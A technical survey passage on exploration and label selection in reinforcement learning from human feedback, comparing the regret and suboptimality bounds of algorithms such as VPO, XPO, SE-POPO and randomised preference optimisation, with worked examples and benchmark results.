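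Selecting a whole batch is harder. APO ranks all pairs before the batch and takes the top ones, which may include many near-duplicates. If 50 pairs have the same feature difference, they all have the same uncertainty, although labelling a few would make the rest much less useful. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead choose the trajectory pairs in each batch jointly, using an approximate D-optimal design, so annotators can label them in parallel with little duplicated work. Their algorithm also has a pure-exploration setting for selecting the policies that produce the trajectories.

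According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), D-optimal design is particularly popular among methods for active preference learning. Kveton and colleagues (2025) adapted it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They bound the worst-case error in the estimated logits, which determine the predicted preference probabilities. Accurate estimates help produce a good policy, but a design that aims for accuracy everywhere may use many labels on differences that barely affect which policy is best.

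*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead ties the choice of pairs directly to the suboptimality of the final policy under a KL-regularised objective. By its own account, it is the first to do this for an offline design, which sets the number of labels for each pair before collecting any. Scheid and colleagues had already bounded the simple regret of a policy learned from an offline design, but for reward without KL regularisation.

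The best design depends on rewards the learner doesn't yet know, a difficulty statisticians had already identified for the Bradley–Terry model. On the A, B, C prompt with plain reward, spending every label on A and B is best only if C is known to be poor. The best design also depends on the objective. Under strong regularisation (η = 1), the optimal policy still answers C fairly often, so a learner that never measures C's reward can't tell how often to use it. Under weak regularisation (η = 10), the optimal policy almost never answers C, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty that matters is between A and B.

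## Optimistic algorithms and their regret bounds

To keep cumulative regret low, a learner should explore only responses that might turn out to be the best. Optimistic algorithms do this by estimating the highest value each policy could plausibly have given the data, then choosing the policy with the highest estimate. If that policy is as good as estimated, the round adds little regret, and if it isn't, the labels should show that the estimate was too high.

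### Why optimism limits regret

Let r* be the true reward, r_t the learner's optimistic estimate in round t, and π_t the best policy under r_t. Write J(r, π) for the value of π if the rewards were r, and J*(r) for the highest value that any policy has under r. Since J*(r_t) equals J(r_t, π_t), the gap of π_t splits into two parts:

J*(r*) − J(r*, π_t) = [J*(r*) − J*(r_t)] + [J(r_t, π_t) − J(r*, π_t)].

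Optimism makes the first bracket zero or negative. The second bracket is how much r_t overestimates the reward of π_t's responses. Any KL penalty cancels in this bracket because both terms use the same policy. The gap is therefore at most the estimation error on the responses the learner is about to sample.

On the A, B, C prompt, suppose the data place A's reward between 0.85 and 1.05 and B's between 0.5 and 1.1, both measured relative to C. The learner picks B because its upper limit is higher. B's true reward is 0.9, so the upper limit is 0.2 too high, which is more than the 0.1 of reward lost by not picking A.

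With linear rewards, both r_t and r* lie in the confidence ellipsoid, so the overestimate is at most 2b_t·w_t(z_t). Here z_t is the feature difference between π_t's response and the baseline against which the learner measures rewards. If the learner also compares those two responses, the determinant of the design matrix grows by a factor of 1 + w_t(z_t)². The determinant starts at λ^d and can't exceed (λ + TL²/d)^d after T rounds, where L is the largest length of a feature difference. When no w_t exceeds 1, taking logarithms gives the elliptic potential lemma, on which APO's bound also rests:

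Σ w_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the w_t by √(T Σ w_t²), which is of order √(dT log T). Multiplying by 2b_t gives a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

This argument bounds the sum but barely constrains any single round. In the running example, with λ = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 76. At most 305 rounds can therefore have an uncertainty of 0.5 or more, but those rounds can come at any time. If the learner first tries some direction in the last round, w_T is large, and so is the bound on the last iterate's gap.

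### VPO: optimism inside the loss

For a large neural network, confidence widths such as b_t·w_t are extremely hard to compute. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduce an algorithm, VPO, that doesn't need them. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood but favours rewards under which some policy would do very well:

r_{t+1} minimises ℓ(r, D_t) − α J*(r).

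Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels D_t collected so far, and α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism. J*(r) includes the KL penalty.

The undetermined constant in the rewards now causes a problem, because adding 100 to every reward would raise J*(r) by 100 without changing the likelihood. Mei and colleagues therefore fix a calibration policy π_cal and allow only rewards whose average under π_cal is zero. This also gives J*(r) a simple form. For the policy π_r that is optimal under r,

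r(x, a) − (1/η) log[π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] = (1/η) log Z(x),

which is the same for every response a. Its average is J*(r), whichever policy supplies the responses. Averaging over π_cal removes the reward term and leaves

J*(r) = −(1/η) E[log(π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x))], with a drawn from π_cal.

The learner can now optimise the policy directly, as in DPO. Each round of VPO has three steps:

1. It draws a prompt and samples two responses from the current policy π_t.
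2. It obtains a label and adds the comparison to the data.
3. It chooses the π_{t+1} that minimises

   −Σ log σ((1/η) log[π(a_s⁺|x_s)/π₀(a_s⁺|x_s)] − (1/η) log[π(a_s⁻|x_s)/π₀(a_s⁻|x_s)]) + (α/η) E[log π(a|x)].

The sum runs over all comparisons so far, where a_s⁺ is the winner and a_s⁻ the loser. The last average is over responses from the calibration policy π_cal. The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The second part pushes the learner away from π_cal by lowering the probability of responses that π_cal would give.

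Suppose that on the A, B, C prompt the learner has compared A with B 100 times and never tried C. Rewards are known to differ by at most 1, η = 10, and the calibration and reference policies are both uniform. The labels indicate that A's reward is about 0.1 higher than B's, but they give no information about C's. J*(r) would be 0.52 if C were 1 unit better than B, and 0.29 if C were 1 unit worse than A. VPO therefore estimates C's reward as 1 unit above B's, and its next policy answers C with probability 0.9998.

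### The VPO regret theorem

The theorem assumes linear rewards, feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most C. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ [J*(r*) − J(r*, π_t)] ≤ Õ(exp(2C + ηC) · √(MdT)),

where M is the largest ratio π_cal(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and Õ hides constants and logarithms. Both responses come from π_t, so counting one policy or averaging two gives the same regret. The required α is proportional to √T, apart from logarithms, so the learner has to know the length of the run in advance.

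The exponential factor greatly affects the size of the bound. In the running example, C = 1 is large enough for the centred weights, and M = 1 with uniform calibration. With hidden factors set to 1 and η = 1, the bound after a million rounds is about 35,000, an average gap of 0.035 per round. With η = 10, the bound falls below one unit per round only after about 80 billion rounds. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best penalty weight for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to an η of 50 to 100.

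The proof uses the same two brackets, but VPO's estimate doesn't have to be fully optimistic. Because r_t minimises the loss, it can promise less than r* only if it fits the data better:

J*(r*) − J*(r_t) ≤ (1/α)[ℓ(r*, D_{t−1}) − ℓ(r_t, D_{t−1})].

With high probability, the right-hand side is at most (2/α)[log(N/δ) − E_t]. N is the number of candidate reward functions, taken to be finite for simplicity. E_t measures how far r_t's label probabilities are from the true ones on the responses of all earlier policies. The first bracket is therefore at most of order 1/√T in every round.

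The second bracket has no such limit, because it concerns the responses of π_t, while E_t concerns only those of π_1 to π_{t−1}. A reward estimate can be accurate on every response the learner has tried and badly wrong on those it is about to try. The determinant argument connects the two only over the whole run. It bounds the total overestimate by a term of order dα plus a multiple of the sum of the E_t. The −2E_t/α terms from the first bracket cancel that multiple. The remainder is of order T/α + dα, which is smallest when α is of order √(T/d), giving the √T rate.

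The theorem therefore doesn't cover the last iterate. VPO also has no separate output policy, so its guarantee carries over only to a random iterate or the mixture of all iterates. Mei and colleagues add that labelling M′ comparisons per round divides the regret bound by √M′. The average gap is then of order 1/√(M′T), so it depends on the total number of labels and not on how the learner divides them among rounds.

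### Algorithms that compute the uncertainty

Other optimistic algorithms use explicit confidence widths. Dueling RL (Pacchiano et al., 2021), which learns from trajectory comparisons, keeps a policy as a candidate for the best if no other policy's estimated value exceeds its own by more than the confidence width b_t·w_t for that pair. The algorithm then compares the two candidates whose difference is most uncertain.

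With high probability, the set contains the best policy π*. Any other policy π in the set then has a gap of at most 2b_t·w_t(π*, π). Half of this bound comes from π still being in the set, and the other half from possible error in the estimated difference between π* and π. The learner compares the pair in the set with the largest w_t, so 2b_t times that pair's w_t bounds the gaps of both policies and hence the averaged regret. VPO's theorem gives no comparable bound for a single round.

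The learner can calculate this limit if it knows κ and the other constants in b_t, so it could return a policy from the round where the limit, 2b_t·w_t, was smallest. The smallest limit can't exceed the average, so this policy has a gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithms, and choosing it takes no held-out comparisons. However, searching all pairs of policies is computationally infeasible for a language model.

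Xiong and colleagues put the exploration entirely into the second response. Their main agent π_t is simply the optimal policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, with no optimism. Under the KL-regularised objective, its gap equals

(θ* − θ̂_t)ᵀ(φ(π*) − φ(π_t)) − (1/η) KL(π* ‖ π_t),

where φ(π) is a policy's average feature vector. The first term is at most b_t·w_t(π*, π_t). Since a gap can't be negative, (1/η) KL(π* ‖ π_t) can't exceed b_t·w_t(π*, π_t) either. This is the origin of the limit on how far the enhancer may move from the main agent: π* always respects it. The enhancer is the policy within this limit whose difference from π_t is most uncertain, so w_t(π*, π_t) is at most the uncertainty of the comparison that the learner makes. The regret bound then follows from the same sum as before. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, choosing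 such policies exactly is intractable for language models, and experiments often use heuristic versions instead.

Count-based exploration replaces the width with a count. If every response has its own feature, the uncertainty about a response tried N times is roughly 1/√N. A language model rarely gives the same response twice, so a plain count is of little use. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) presents COPO, which estimates a pseudo-count with a small additional network. The network is trained to predict random coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, attached to earlier prompt–response pairs. The average of N flips has an expected square of 1/N, so the network's output is small for familiar responses and large for new ones. COPO adds a bonus based on this output to the DPO loss. It therefore favours responses that the data cover poorly, whereas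 VPO moves away from a fixed policy regardless of the counts. COPO's published tests measure how the final Zephyr and Llama-3 models score on benchmarks, not regret during training.

### When optimistic learners compare the wrong responses

In the running example, VPO's optimism about C produces a policy that answers C with probability 0.9998. VPO draws both responses from that policy, so it nearly always compares C with itself, which provides no information. On average, it takes about 3,000 rounds before VPO compares C with A or B, and each of those rounds has a gap of about 1. A single comparison of C with A would have been more useful than all the comparisons of C with itself.

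Li and Yan prove that the problem can last for an exponentially long time. Their first instance has no prompts and three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy is uniform. The calibration policy gives each bad response a probability below 1/4, so the good response has a probability above 1/2. The learner is given only that rewards lie between 0 and r_max.

The run goes wrong as follows:

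1. VPO starts from a uniform policy, so with probability 4/9 both responses in the first round are bad.
2. The label then concerns only the difference between the bad responses and leaves the good one's reward open.
3. J*(r) measures value relative to the calibration policy, which mostly gives the good response. It is therefore largest when the good response has reward 0 and at least one bad response has reward r_max.
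4. The next policy gives the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(η·r_max)), so it almost certainly samples two bad responses again.

If η·r_max is at least 3, then with probability at least 0.16 the policy has a gap of at least ½ in every round from round 2 to round exp(η·r_max)/2. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for η = 10 and about 240 million for η = 20. Regret grows linearly over these rounds for any α. This is consistent with the theorem of Mei and colleagues, whose exponential factor allows for such a delay, but it shows that better analysis alone can't remove the factor.

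The instance depends on the calibration policy. Mei and colleagues set this policy equal to the reference policy in their bandit simulations. Doing the same here would give each bad response a probability of 1/3, which the proof doesn't cover. But uniform calibration doesn't prevent long delays in general, as the A, B, C example shows.

An obvious repair is to draw the second response from the calibration policy so that the learner compares what it is uncertain about, but this can fail. Li and Yan describe two other optimistic algorithms, XPO and SELM, as doing this with the reference policy for calibration. In their second instance, one response has reward 0, and the other two have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy gives the zero-reward response with probability 1 − 2/K and each of the others with probability 1/K. The second response in a comparison is then nearly always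 the zero-reward one, which loses to both of the others. The learner can't tell which of those two is better, so it uses them equally often.

For penalty weights of at most 1 and K up to exp(η·r_max), Li and Yan prove that this has probability at least 1/64 and leaves a gap of at least 0.01 in every round from the second until round K or exp(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. These constants are very conservative. With r_max = 10, K = 10,000 and η = 10, the gap is about 0.93 and can last for 10,000 rounds. But the delay is exponential in r_max only if K is too, and in that case the reference policy almost never gives a good response.

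### A moving point of comparison

To fix this, Li and Yan replace the fixed calibration policy with the learner's current policy, π_t. The update in round t chooses rewards under which some new policy is much better than π_t, and the next round compares one response from π_t with one from π_{t+1}. The learner is therefore optimistic about the same difference that it then measures. In their first instance, a learner that has seen only bad responses can increase J*(r) by raising the good response's reward, because π_t rarely gives that response. The next policy tries the good response, and the learner compares it with a bad one.

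For A responses and no prompts, the regret of Li and Yan's algorithm is at most

(τ + K^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, r_max and log T,

where β = 1/η is the penalty weight. The constants τ and K describe how well the reference policy agrees with human preferences: whenever one response's e^r is at least τ times another's, the reference policy must give it at least 1/K times the other's probability. A poor reference policy does limited harm under a small penalty. With K = 10,000 and β = 0.1, K^β is about 2.5, whereas the second instance shows that comparing with a fixed reference policy can make regret grow in proportion to K.

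In exchange, the regret bound grows faster with T. The exponent in T^((β+1)/(β+2)) is ½ without a penalty, 0.52 for β = 0.1 and ⅔ for β = 1, so after a million rounds this term is 1,000, about 1,400 and 10,000 respectively. Li and Yan conjecture that a learner can avoid the exponential factors only by accepting faster growth in regret. They leave open whether their rate is the best possible, and other analyses of KL-regularised objectives obtain regret of order log T.

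The result is far from applicable to a language model because, without a penalty, the bound includes a term of order A²·r_max·√T, and A, the number of possible responses, is enormous. The algorithm also outputs all T policies, so the developer still has to choose one.

### From regret to an output policy

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduces XPO and bounds the suboptimality of the single policy it returns. XPO's loss is close to VPO's but uses the reference policy for calibration. The algorithm returns the iterate with the highest value under the true regularised objective. The proof first bounds regret, which also bounds the best iterate's suboptimality. In practice, the developer has to pick this iterate using held-out comparisons, and any selection error adds to the suboptimality bounded in the theorem. The bound also grows exponentially with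 the reward range, which Xie and colleagues suspected was unavoidable.

SE-POPO, the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoids that growth by gradually improving the opponent. Suppose the best response has reward 10 and a candidate has reward 5. Against an opponent with reward 0, they win 99.995% and 99.33% of the time, a difference of less than 0.7 percentage points. Against an opponent with reward 5, they win 99.33% and 50% of the time, a difference of about 49 percentage points. The candidate's weakness is easier to detect against the second opponent because the difference is about 74 times as large.

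A lemma shows that if the candidate is at most 1 unit better than the opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability against that opponent, where R_max is the reward range. The exponential factor appears only when the candidate is far better than the opponent.

SE-POPO runs a subroutine called POPO in each interval of T rounds. POPO compares responses from its current policy with responses from a fixed opponent. Its optimism term uses the policy's predicted win rate against that opponent instead of J*(r). Its regret in win probability is therefore of order √(dT log N) up to logarithms, with no factor that depends on R_max. The regret bound also includes a term that grows with the KL penalty and is negligible when the penalty is small enough. POPO returns the uniform mixture of its T iterates.

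That mixture becomes the opponent in the next interval. In the first interval, the opponent is the reference policy, which may be R_max worse than the best policy. A high win rate against such a poor opponent still ensures that the new policy is at least about 1 unit better on most prompts. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is within 1 unit of the best response on most prompts, and the lemma applies to the final interval. SE-POPO outputs the uniform mixture of the last interval's iterates, not the last iterate or a mixture over the whole run.

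Its suboptimality is of order R_max³·√(d log(N/δ)/T), up to logarithms. An ε-optimal policy therefore needs about dR_max⁶ log(N/δ)/ε² labels per interval, and

dR_max⁷ log(N/δ)/ε²

in total. The theorem measures suboptimality in plain reward and requires a KL penalty that shrinks faster than 1/√T. It also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends the result to more general models.

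At R_max = 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10⁷, far smaller than the square of VPO's exponential factor, which is about 10⁵² with η = 10. But APO's label requirement grows with κ, which is only about 22,000 at R_max = 10 and exceeds R_max⁷ only when R_max is above about 21.5. Although this bound and APO's rest on different assumptions and omit different constants, the comparison suggests that polynomial growth helps mainly when some responses beat others almost every time.

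SE-POPO's theorem doesn't bound regret over the whole run. In the early intervals, the opponent and the learner's policies may all be several units of reward below the best policy. The table shows what each algorithm compares and what its theorems cover.

| Algorithm | Sources of the two responses | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | The two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain | Averaged regret |
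| Xiong and colleagues' algorithm | Main agent and enhancer | Main-agent and averaged regret |
| VPO | Current policy, twice | Regret of the current policy |
| Li and Yan's algorithm | Previous and current policies | Regret of the current policy |
| XPO | Current and reference policies | Gap of the best iterate |
| SE-POPO | Current policy and the previous interval's mixture | Gap of the last interval's mixture |

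### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. They compared it with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration term. The first two columns of results show win rates judged by the reward model used in training, first on prompts like the training prompts and then on prompts from AlpacaEval. The last two columns show scores from a different judge on public benchmarks, with a length-adjusted win rate for AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score out of 10 for MT-Bench.

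| Model after the third round | Training-like prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

These figures measure the last model, not the quality of responses during training. They don't test the policy in the theorem either. The code draws both responses from the latest model, continues training from that model, and never forms a mixture. It also sets the exploration term to zero in the third round.

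SE-POPO leads by about one percentage point on the training reward model and four points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers chose the strength of exploration for XPO and SE-POPO by their AlpacaEval performance, so the comparison with DPO on that benchmark favours both. A separate test with iterative DPO supports the argument about opponents. After the third round, the win rate was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when the second came from the initial model.

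Mei and colleagues measure regret over whole runs, but only in simulated bandits. With 10 responses and random rewards, VPO with a suitable α had lower cumulative regret in the long term than a learner without optimism, averaged over 50 runs. Its regret was slightly higher in the first 100 rounds, as one would expect from a learner that explores early.

Mei and colleagues' language-model results show why the choice of iterate matters. They trained Zephyr-7B with VPO for three rounds and compared it with published figures for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, VPO scored 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2% after successive rounds, and DPO scored 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2%. The 22.5% that Mei and colleagues highlight comes from the first round. The final models are practically tied on this benchmark, although VPO's is slightly ahead on MT-Bench, with 7.61 against 7.46.

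The VPO paper also reports an experiment on summarising Reddit posts that tracked the win rate against the starting model throughout training. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's, and a smaller α reduced the fluctuation. The paper suggests that the optimism term causes the fluctuation by making the learner collect more unfamiliar data. VPO overtook online DPO later in training, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point could still have ended up with one of its weaker policies.

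## Randomised exploration: one algorithm with a setting for each criterion

An optimistic learner has to search for the policy with the highest plausible value, which is easy with three responses but can be intractable in tasks with several steps. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search with randomised preference optimisation (RPO), in which the learner guesses a reward at random and follows the best policy for that guess. A setting α determines where the random guesses are centred. They prove a bound on cumulative regret for α = 1 and on the suboptimality of the output policy for α = 0. The rest of the training loop stays the same, so comparing the two settings shows what a learner needs to do differently for each criterion.

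### Why the exploration bonus is hard to maximise

In a task with several steps, an optimistic learner would choose the policy π that maximises

θ̂_tᵀφ(π) + b_t·w_t(π, π_{t−1}),

with the average features φ(π) and the uncertainty w_t defined as before. Without the second term, the exploration bonus, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Reward adds up over steps, so the learner could use dynamic programming: find the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. The bonus doesn't add up over steps.

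Suppose a robot paints two tiles, each red or blue, and the only uncertain feature is the number of red tiles minus the number of blue ones. The previous policy painted one of each. A comparison with that policy is informative only if the robot paints both tiles the same colour. The best colour for the second tile therefore depends on the first, so the robot can't plan the tiles separately. With 20 tiles there are about a million combinations.

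In general, the learner has to maximise a convex function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) met the same obstacle in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, where the learner observes only the total reward of each trajectory. With S states, A actions, H steps and K episodes, their optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAH√K, but it is computationally hard even when the learner knows how actions change the state. A randomised version runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), or about 32 for 100 states and 10 actions. Dueling RL and REGIME also require the learner to maximise such a bonus over policies. Special cases may still be easy. For instance, the tile example is easy once one thinks of comparing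 all red with all blue.

The bonus also equals the largest value of uᵀ(φ(π) − φ(π_{t−1})) over all vectors u with uᵀV_t u ≤ b_t². For a fixed u, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning. Finding the best u is hard, so RPO draws one at random. In the tile example, a random weight on "red minus blue" is either positive or negative, so the best policy for it paints both tiles red or both blue, and either choice is informative.

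### The algorithm

In each round t, RPO takes four steps:

1. It draws reward weights θ̃_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean αθ̂_t and covariance b_t²V_t⁻¹.
2. It computes a policy π_t whose value under θ̃_t is within 1/√T of the best possible.
3. It runs π_t and the previous round's policy π_{t−1} once each and asks a person to compare the trajectories.
4. It adds the comparison to the data and fits the next estimate θ̂_{t+1} by maximum likelihood.

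After T rounds, RPO averages all its estimates and outputs a policy π̂ that is nearly optimal for the average.

The second step relies on an "RL oracle", a subroutine that solves any reinforcement learning problem with a known reward to the required accuracy. In practice, developers would use an algorithm such as PPO, which has no such guarantee in general. PPO also learns by trial and error, but the bad policies it tries don't add to the regret R(T), which counts only the policies that RPO runs for comparison. Leaving them out makes sense in a simulator, but a physical robot could break during these trials.

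The covariance makes the draws vary most in the directions that the data cover worst. With α = 1, the draws scatter around the current estimate, so the learner follows the estimate where the data are clear and experiments elsewhere. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method in which the learner acts on a random draw from the rewards that are still plausible.

With α = 0, the draws scatter around zero and the labels do not affect which policies the learner tries, because V_t depends only on the trajectories' features and b_t only on the round. A developer could therefore run all T rounds before collecting any labels, as with REGIME.

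This is also why regret can be linear with α = 0. On the A, B, C prompt, the procedure treats the three responses identically. If the policy before round 1 is also random, every iterate, including the last one, π_T, answers A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, however many labels the learner has. The expected gap is about 0.367 in every round, so expected regret is about 367 after 1,000 rounds and 367,000 after a million. The learner can still estimate the rewards from the comparisons, and with enough of them π̂ almost certainly answers A.

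With α = 1, the learner moves away from C once the data show that it is bad. It also recovers in the case where VPO got stuck, after 100 comparisons of A with B and none of C. With δ = 0.05, the theoretical value of b_t is about 11, and the draw ranks C highest in about half of all rounds. Within a few rounds, there is usually a useful comparison, in which one round's policy answers C and the previous round's answered A or B.

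The same large b_t makes the learner slow to settle on A. After n direct comparisons of A and B, the drawn difference between them has a standard deviation of about b_t/√n. By round 100,000, b_t is about 15, so the learner would still rank B above A in 5% of its draws after about 60,000 comparisons, although 1,080 are enough to identify the better response with 95% confidence.

### The lemma behind both guarantees

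Both proofs depend on how often a random draw is optimistic. Take any continuous convex function f of the reward weights, and an ellipsoid of plausible weights. A Gaussian draw with the same centre and matching covariance gives f a value at least as high as its maximum over the whole ellipsoid with probability at least

p = 1/(4√(eπ)) ≈ 0.086.

This holds because f reaches its maximum over the ellipsoid at a point on the boundary and, being convex, is at least that large everywhere beyond the flat surface that touches the ellipsoid there. The draw lands beyond that surface with probability about 0.159, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1. The lemma uses a simpler lower bound on this probability.

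Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply the lemma to

Δ_t(θ) = max over π of θᵀ(φ(π) − φ(π_{t−1})),

the largest improvement on the previous policy that would be possible if θ were the true weights. This function is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. The argument requires the learner to fix the comparison policy before the draw, and π_{t−1} meets that condition.

### The regret bound with α = 1

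With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. It is enough to bound the gaps of the π_t, and the proof splits each one:

gap(π_t) ≤ [Δ_t(θ*) − Δ_t(θ̃_t)] + (θ̃_t − θ*)ᵀ(φ(π_t) − φ(π_{t−1})) + 1/√T.

The bracket measures how far the draw underestimates the possible improvement. An optimistic algorithm keeps it at or below zero in every round. RPO doesn't, but its draw is optimistic with probability at least 0.086, so the proof compares the actual draw with a typical optimistic one. With high probability, both lie in the confidence ellipsoid enlarged by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms. The bracket is therefore at most of order b_t√d times the average of w_t(π_t, π_{t−1}) over optimistic draws. That average is at most 1/p, or about 12, times the average over all draws.

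The product in the middle is the drawn reward's error on the two policies the learner is about to run. As in the optimistic proofs, it is at most the enlarged radius times w_t(π_t, π_{t−1}), and the elliptic potential lemma bounds the sum of these uncertainties by order √(dT), up to logarithms. The learner observes the features of single trajectories rather than the policies' average features, so the proof adds a concentration inequality to bound the difference.

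The factor d³ under the square root has three sources. The radius b_t contributes √(κd), the enlargement for random draws contributes √d, and the potential lemma contributes √(dT). An optimistic algorithm wouldn't need the enlargement, so randomisation increases the bound by a factor of about √d.

### The suboptimality bound with α = 0

For the output policy, the bound is of order √(κd³/T), again up to logarithms. Like the analysis of APO, the proof starts from the average error of the estimates:

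SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (1/T) Σ (θ* − θ̂_t)ᵀ(φ(π*) − φ(π̂)) + 1/√T.

The regret proof only has to bound each round's error on the difference between π_t and π_{t−1}, which the learner measures in that round. The final-policy proof has to bound the error on the difference between π* and π̂, but the learner may never have run either policy and doesn't know π̂ until the end. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore bound the error over every pair of policies at once.

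By the triangle inequality, no pair is more than twice as uncertain as the most uncertain comparison with π_{t−1}. Finding that comparison exactly again requires solving the intractable problem, but the lemma shows that a random draw is good enough. When the Gaussian is centred at zero, the uncertainty of comparing π_t with π_{t−1} is within a factor of order √d of the largest, up to logarithms, with probability at least 0.086. The uncertainties of the pairs that the learner compares therefore bound those of all other pairs, and the potential lemma gives the 1/√T rate.

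To reach this accuracy, the learner uses labels that don't help to find the best policy. It keeps comparing B with C, although it only has to establish that A beats both. In return, the average estimate is accurate for every pair of policies. If a developer later has to forbid some policies, they can use the same estimate to pick the best of the rest, and the proof gives the same bound relative to the best permitted policy, whereas a regret bound gives no comparable guarantee.

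RPO's label requirement, of order κd³/ε², is lower than REGIME's when d is smaller than κ, leaving out constants and other factors.

### Collecting labels in batches

In its basic form, RPO asks for a label in every round and can't update its estimate until the answer arrives. The batched variant, LRPO-OD (lazy randomised preference optimisation with optimal design), separates running policies from asking people:

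1. The learner draws weights around the estimate from the last batch. It runs each resulting policy against the policy that is nearly optimal for that estimate, and stores the trajectory pairs without labels.
2. It tracks what the determinant of the design matrix would be if it had a label for every stored pair. Once this exceeds the value at the last update by a factor of 1 + C, it closes the batch.
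3. It selects pairs one at a time, always taking the one that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the level that labelling every pair once would give, or when it has selected as many pairs as the batch contains.
4. People label the selected pairs in parallel, and the learner updates its estimate.

In the design problem, the learner can select a pair more than once, but this helps only if repeated labels are independent. Greedy selection works well because each further comparison in a similar direction adds less to the logarithm of the determinant. For λ above 1, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum possible with the same number of labels.

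The theorem for LRPO-OD bounds regret by order √((1 + C)κd³T), up to logarithms, and has no counterpart for suboptimality. The number of batches is at most

(d/log(1 + C)) · log(1 + T(LH)²/(λd)),

where H is the effective horizon and L bounds the length of the features at each step. With d = 3, C = 1, λ = 2 and L = H = 1, a run of a million rounds has at most 52 batches. Annotators would receive work 52 times instead of a million times. The theorem doesn't promise that they will have fewer pairs to label in total.

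### How many labels low regret requires

No method can guarantee many fewer labels in the worst case without higher regret. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study learners that pick two actions in every round and decide whether to ask for a label. Regret counts every round, labelled or not. They prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order T^(1−β) on every problem, then on some problem it asks for at least order T^(2β) labels. The table gives these bounds for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

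| Regret | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| √T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
| T^(2/3) = 10,000 | T^(2/3) = 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) ≈ 32,000 | √T = 1,000 |

The proof starts with a bandit in which the learner chooses whether to see each reward. Suppose the best of A arms has a reward Δ higher than another arm's. A second problem raises the other arm's reward by 2Δ, which makes it the best arm. A low-regret learner must use this arm in fewer than half of the rounds in the first problem and more than half in the second. Only observations of this arm help distinguish the problems, and each provides information of order Δ². The learner therefore needs about 1/Δ² observations per arm, or A/Δ² in total. Setting Δ to √A·T^(−β) makes this total T^(2β).

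Sekhari and colleagues extend the bandit result to comparisons. A learner that observes rewards can simulate a comparison by trying two actions in successive rounds and declaring the one with the higher reward the winner. A method that needed few comparisons would therefore also need few rewards, which the bandit result rules out.

The rate matches the sample complexity of the output policy. Regret of T^(1−β) means an average gap of ε = T^(−β), so T^(2β) = 1/ε², the usual number of labels needed to find an ε-optimal policy.

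But the hard problem changes with T, and a fixed problem can be much easier. AURORA, an algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function that fits the labels so far and collects a new label only when these functions imply different best actions. If the best action leads by at least Δ in every context, AURORA collects on the order of 1/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithms and factors for the number of actions and the complexity of the function class. On the A, B, C prompt, it would stop collecting labels once only A could be the best response, and would then add no more regret. Tracking every function that fits the labels is impractical for a large neural network.

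### Randomising the environment model too

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, had already used random draws to avoid the intractable computation that optimism requires. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, works in linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. It adds Gaussian noise to the reward estimate and to its estimates of future value at every step, then finds the best policy by dynamic programming. Like RPO, it compares each policy with the previous one. Wu and Sun point out that two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic.

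PR-LSVI also selects which pairs to label. It requests a label only if two reward functions drawn at random from the current Gaussian would disagree about the two trajectories by more than a threshold ε on average. If σ is the scale of the reward noise, the average disagreement is about 1.13σ times the pair's uncertainty w_t, so the rule skips pairs that past labels already cover well. Each requested label increases the determinant of the design matrix by at least a minimum factor, which limits the number of labels to order 1/ε². Each round without a label adds regret of order ε. With ε = T^(−β), regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of labels is of order T^(2β), which matches the lower bound in its dependence on T. The threshold is a simple form of active query selection, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that this work doesn't address it.

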